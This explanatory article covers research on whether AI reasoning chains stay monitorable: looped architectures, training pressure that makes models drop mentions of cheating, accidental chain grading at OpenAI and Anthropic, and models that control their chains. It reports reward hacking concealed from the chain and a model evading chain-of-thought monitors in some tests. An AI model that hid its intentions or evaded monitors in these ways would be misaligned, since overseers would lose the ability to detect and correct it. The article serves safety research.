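If each layer could do one operation per pass, a calculation with 1,000 dependent operations would take a 100-layer network at least 10 tokens. Running all 100 layers twice per token would cut that to 5, and running only 20 of them twice would cut it to 9. Real layers don't divide the work so neatly, but more passes leave fewer steps that have to go through the text. Huginn, the small looped model that Cui and Ye studied, could switch from one answer to another without writing any text.

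Some experimental models pass their reasoning from one step to the next as activations, without producing tokens in between. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to write down any of their reasoning.

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used it in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, under the name "recurrent depth". According to an October article in the newsletter Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory and costing less to run.

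OpenAI's staff have confirmed part of the report. Pachocki and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses “recurrent depth”?* (Kahn, 2026). Pachocki also wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". These statements imply that Astra loops to some extent, but don't establish how many layers repeat or how often.

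According to Understanding AI, OpenAI also confirmed in Astra's system card, the safety document it published with the model, that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In an independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded 20% of the time, for example, its odds would be 0.25 (20% divided by 80%), and Astra's would be 2.15, which is a success rate of about 68%.

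It is less certain how much of this comes from looping. The two models come from different companies and differ in far more than their layers. In September, Pachocki said that monitoring could become more challenging "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In November, OpenAI listed both "some architectural changes" and lower perplexity as things that improve reasoning without a chain of thought. The two statements can both be true, since a better base model would need to write less even without loops.

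Several of the experts Kahn quotes were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. If a modest amount of looping makes a model cheaper, competitors have a reason to adopt it and use more. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, similarly argued in an open letter that companies that rely on monitorability for safety shouldn't go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

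### Training that acts on the chain

Reinforcement learning usually scores the final answer and not the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues compare a chain trained this way to the model's activations, which training changes only to the extent that they help produce a rewarded answer. The chain can therefore contain things that the model would lose reward for putting in its answer, such as an intention to cheat.

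This changes if the reward also depends on the chain. Suppose cheating earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and a grader deducts half a point if the chain mentions cheating. A model that cheats then gets 0.5 if it mentions the cheating and 1 if it doesn't. Training therefore favors removing the mention, even though the penalty was meant to discourage cheating.

Google saw this pattern in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of reward hacks that the chain did not reveal rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while mentions of hacking in the chains fell by 61%. In a comparable run where the chain was hidden from the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed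 roughly constant. Pressure on the chain is therefore the likely cause, although the comparison rests on only two runs.

#### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had done so by mistake. In some of the training for recent models, the language models that assigned rewards could read the chains. The company found the problem by scanning its earlier training runs with an automatic detector it had built. It concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

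Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence for that conclusion. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages, and OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards from letting a grader see the chain of thought. To check cause and effect on a smaller scale, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in the score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

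Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect. A small effect would be hard to detect, because even two graders that can't see the chain disagree when their prompts differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, for instance, a further 1% of changed verdicts could go unnoticed. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens, in which case the undetected pressure could have affected up to 0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³, or 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than the training in most published experiments on the subject.

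The monitorability score could also miss the damage that matters most. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward each time. That is 15 attempts in every million across the whole run (the review gives ten times as many, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to drop those mentions while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A monitor could still catch it taking a harmful action, but researchers would lose an early warning about its goals.

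Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It estimated a perhaps 3% chance that the grading had suppressed signs of misaligned goals. Both numbers are one reviewer's judgement, and OpenAI supplied some of the supporting facts without the underlying data. Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger share of its training, exposing the chains of thought in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

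Even when graders see only the answer, training a model to give more acceptable answers can also make its reasoning look more acceptable, because the same weights produce both. Redwood thinks this spillover, or training on text from earlier models with unreliable chains, could plausibly matter more than the accidental grading did.

#### Rewarding informative chains

Pressure on the chain can also work in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain for carrying information about the model's own output. They measure this as mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain Z reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

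I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at a task. Before anyone reads the chain, the uncertainty about whether it will cheat is 1 bit. If the chain always reveals whether it will cheat, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the model writes the same chain either way, the mutual information is zero.

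This reward uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. Training with it improved monitorability in all three models whose chains had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. In models without this problem, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the models' answers depend more on the chain.

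A chain of thought can be informative without being readable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proves that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The monitor may be unable to extract the information, or may extract it and apply the wrong test. For example, a chain written in a private code could in principle score well on mutual information. The results are still evidence that training on the chain doesn't always damage it, since the effect depends on what the reward favours.

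### Length and cost

In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI found that models tended to be easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, since a longer chain gives a monitor more to read. It then trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model with a long chain could roughly match a larger model with a short one, and was easier to monitor. The larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can stay in the activations.

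Choosing the smaller model means using many more tokens and accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Inc. Russia points out that longer reasoning can add a lot of cost and delay for a company that handles millions of requests. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep chains short, and a length limit during training pushes the model to write less. OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once, and one of them was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

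A longer chain of thought doesn't necessarily disclose more. In Anthropic's hint tests, the chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. OpenAI compared the same models at different levels of effort, whereas Anthropic compared chains whose length varied on its own, often with the difficulty of the question. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can raise monitorability, but that allowing longer contexts during training may reduce that gain even as performance improves.

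A developer can also ask for more reasoning only when it is needed. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had written little at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor was given only the models' replies to the questions, so the useful information was mostly in the new reasoning.

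### Controlling the chain, and two imperfect proxies

Besides no-CoT capability, OpenAI's November study measured controllability, a model's ability to change features of its chain of thought. OpenAI had introduced a test of this in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The test gives a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The 13 models tested in March complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, however, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

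The evidence on what raises controllability has also changed quickly. In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on maths cut the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter model by more than a factor of ten. In November, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reported that controllability rose during reinforcement learning in Astra-class models. Model size and the variety of training tasks could both explain the difference. Models trained on the chains of thought of a more controllable "teacher" model also became more controllable, so the trait can pass from one generation to the next through training data.

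OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without a chain may still tend to write one. A model that writes in lowercase on request can follow instructions, but it wouldn't necessarily hide anything unprompted. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) treats the link between controllability and monitorability as an open question.

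Some evidence suggests that the two are connected. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* describes models that became less monitorable after training to adopt a persona, although that training did not involve concealment. The researchers also studied requesting transparency in the prompt as a way to improve monitorability.

OpenAI concludes that its two proxies together suggest that models become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Direct tests of its next model partly support this. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests", though monitors that read both the chain and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.
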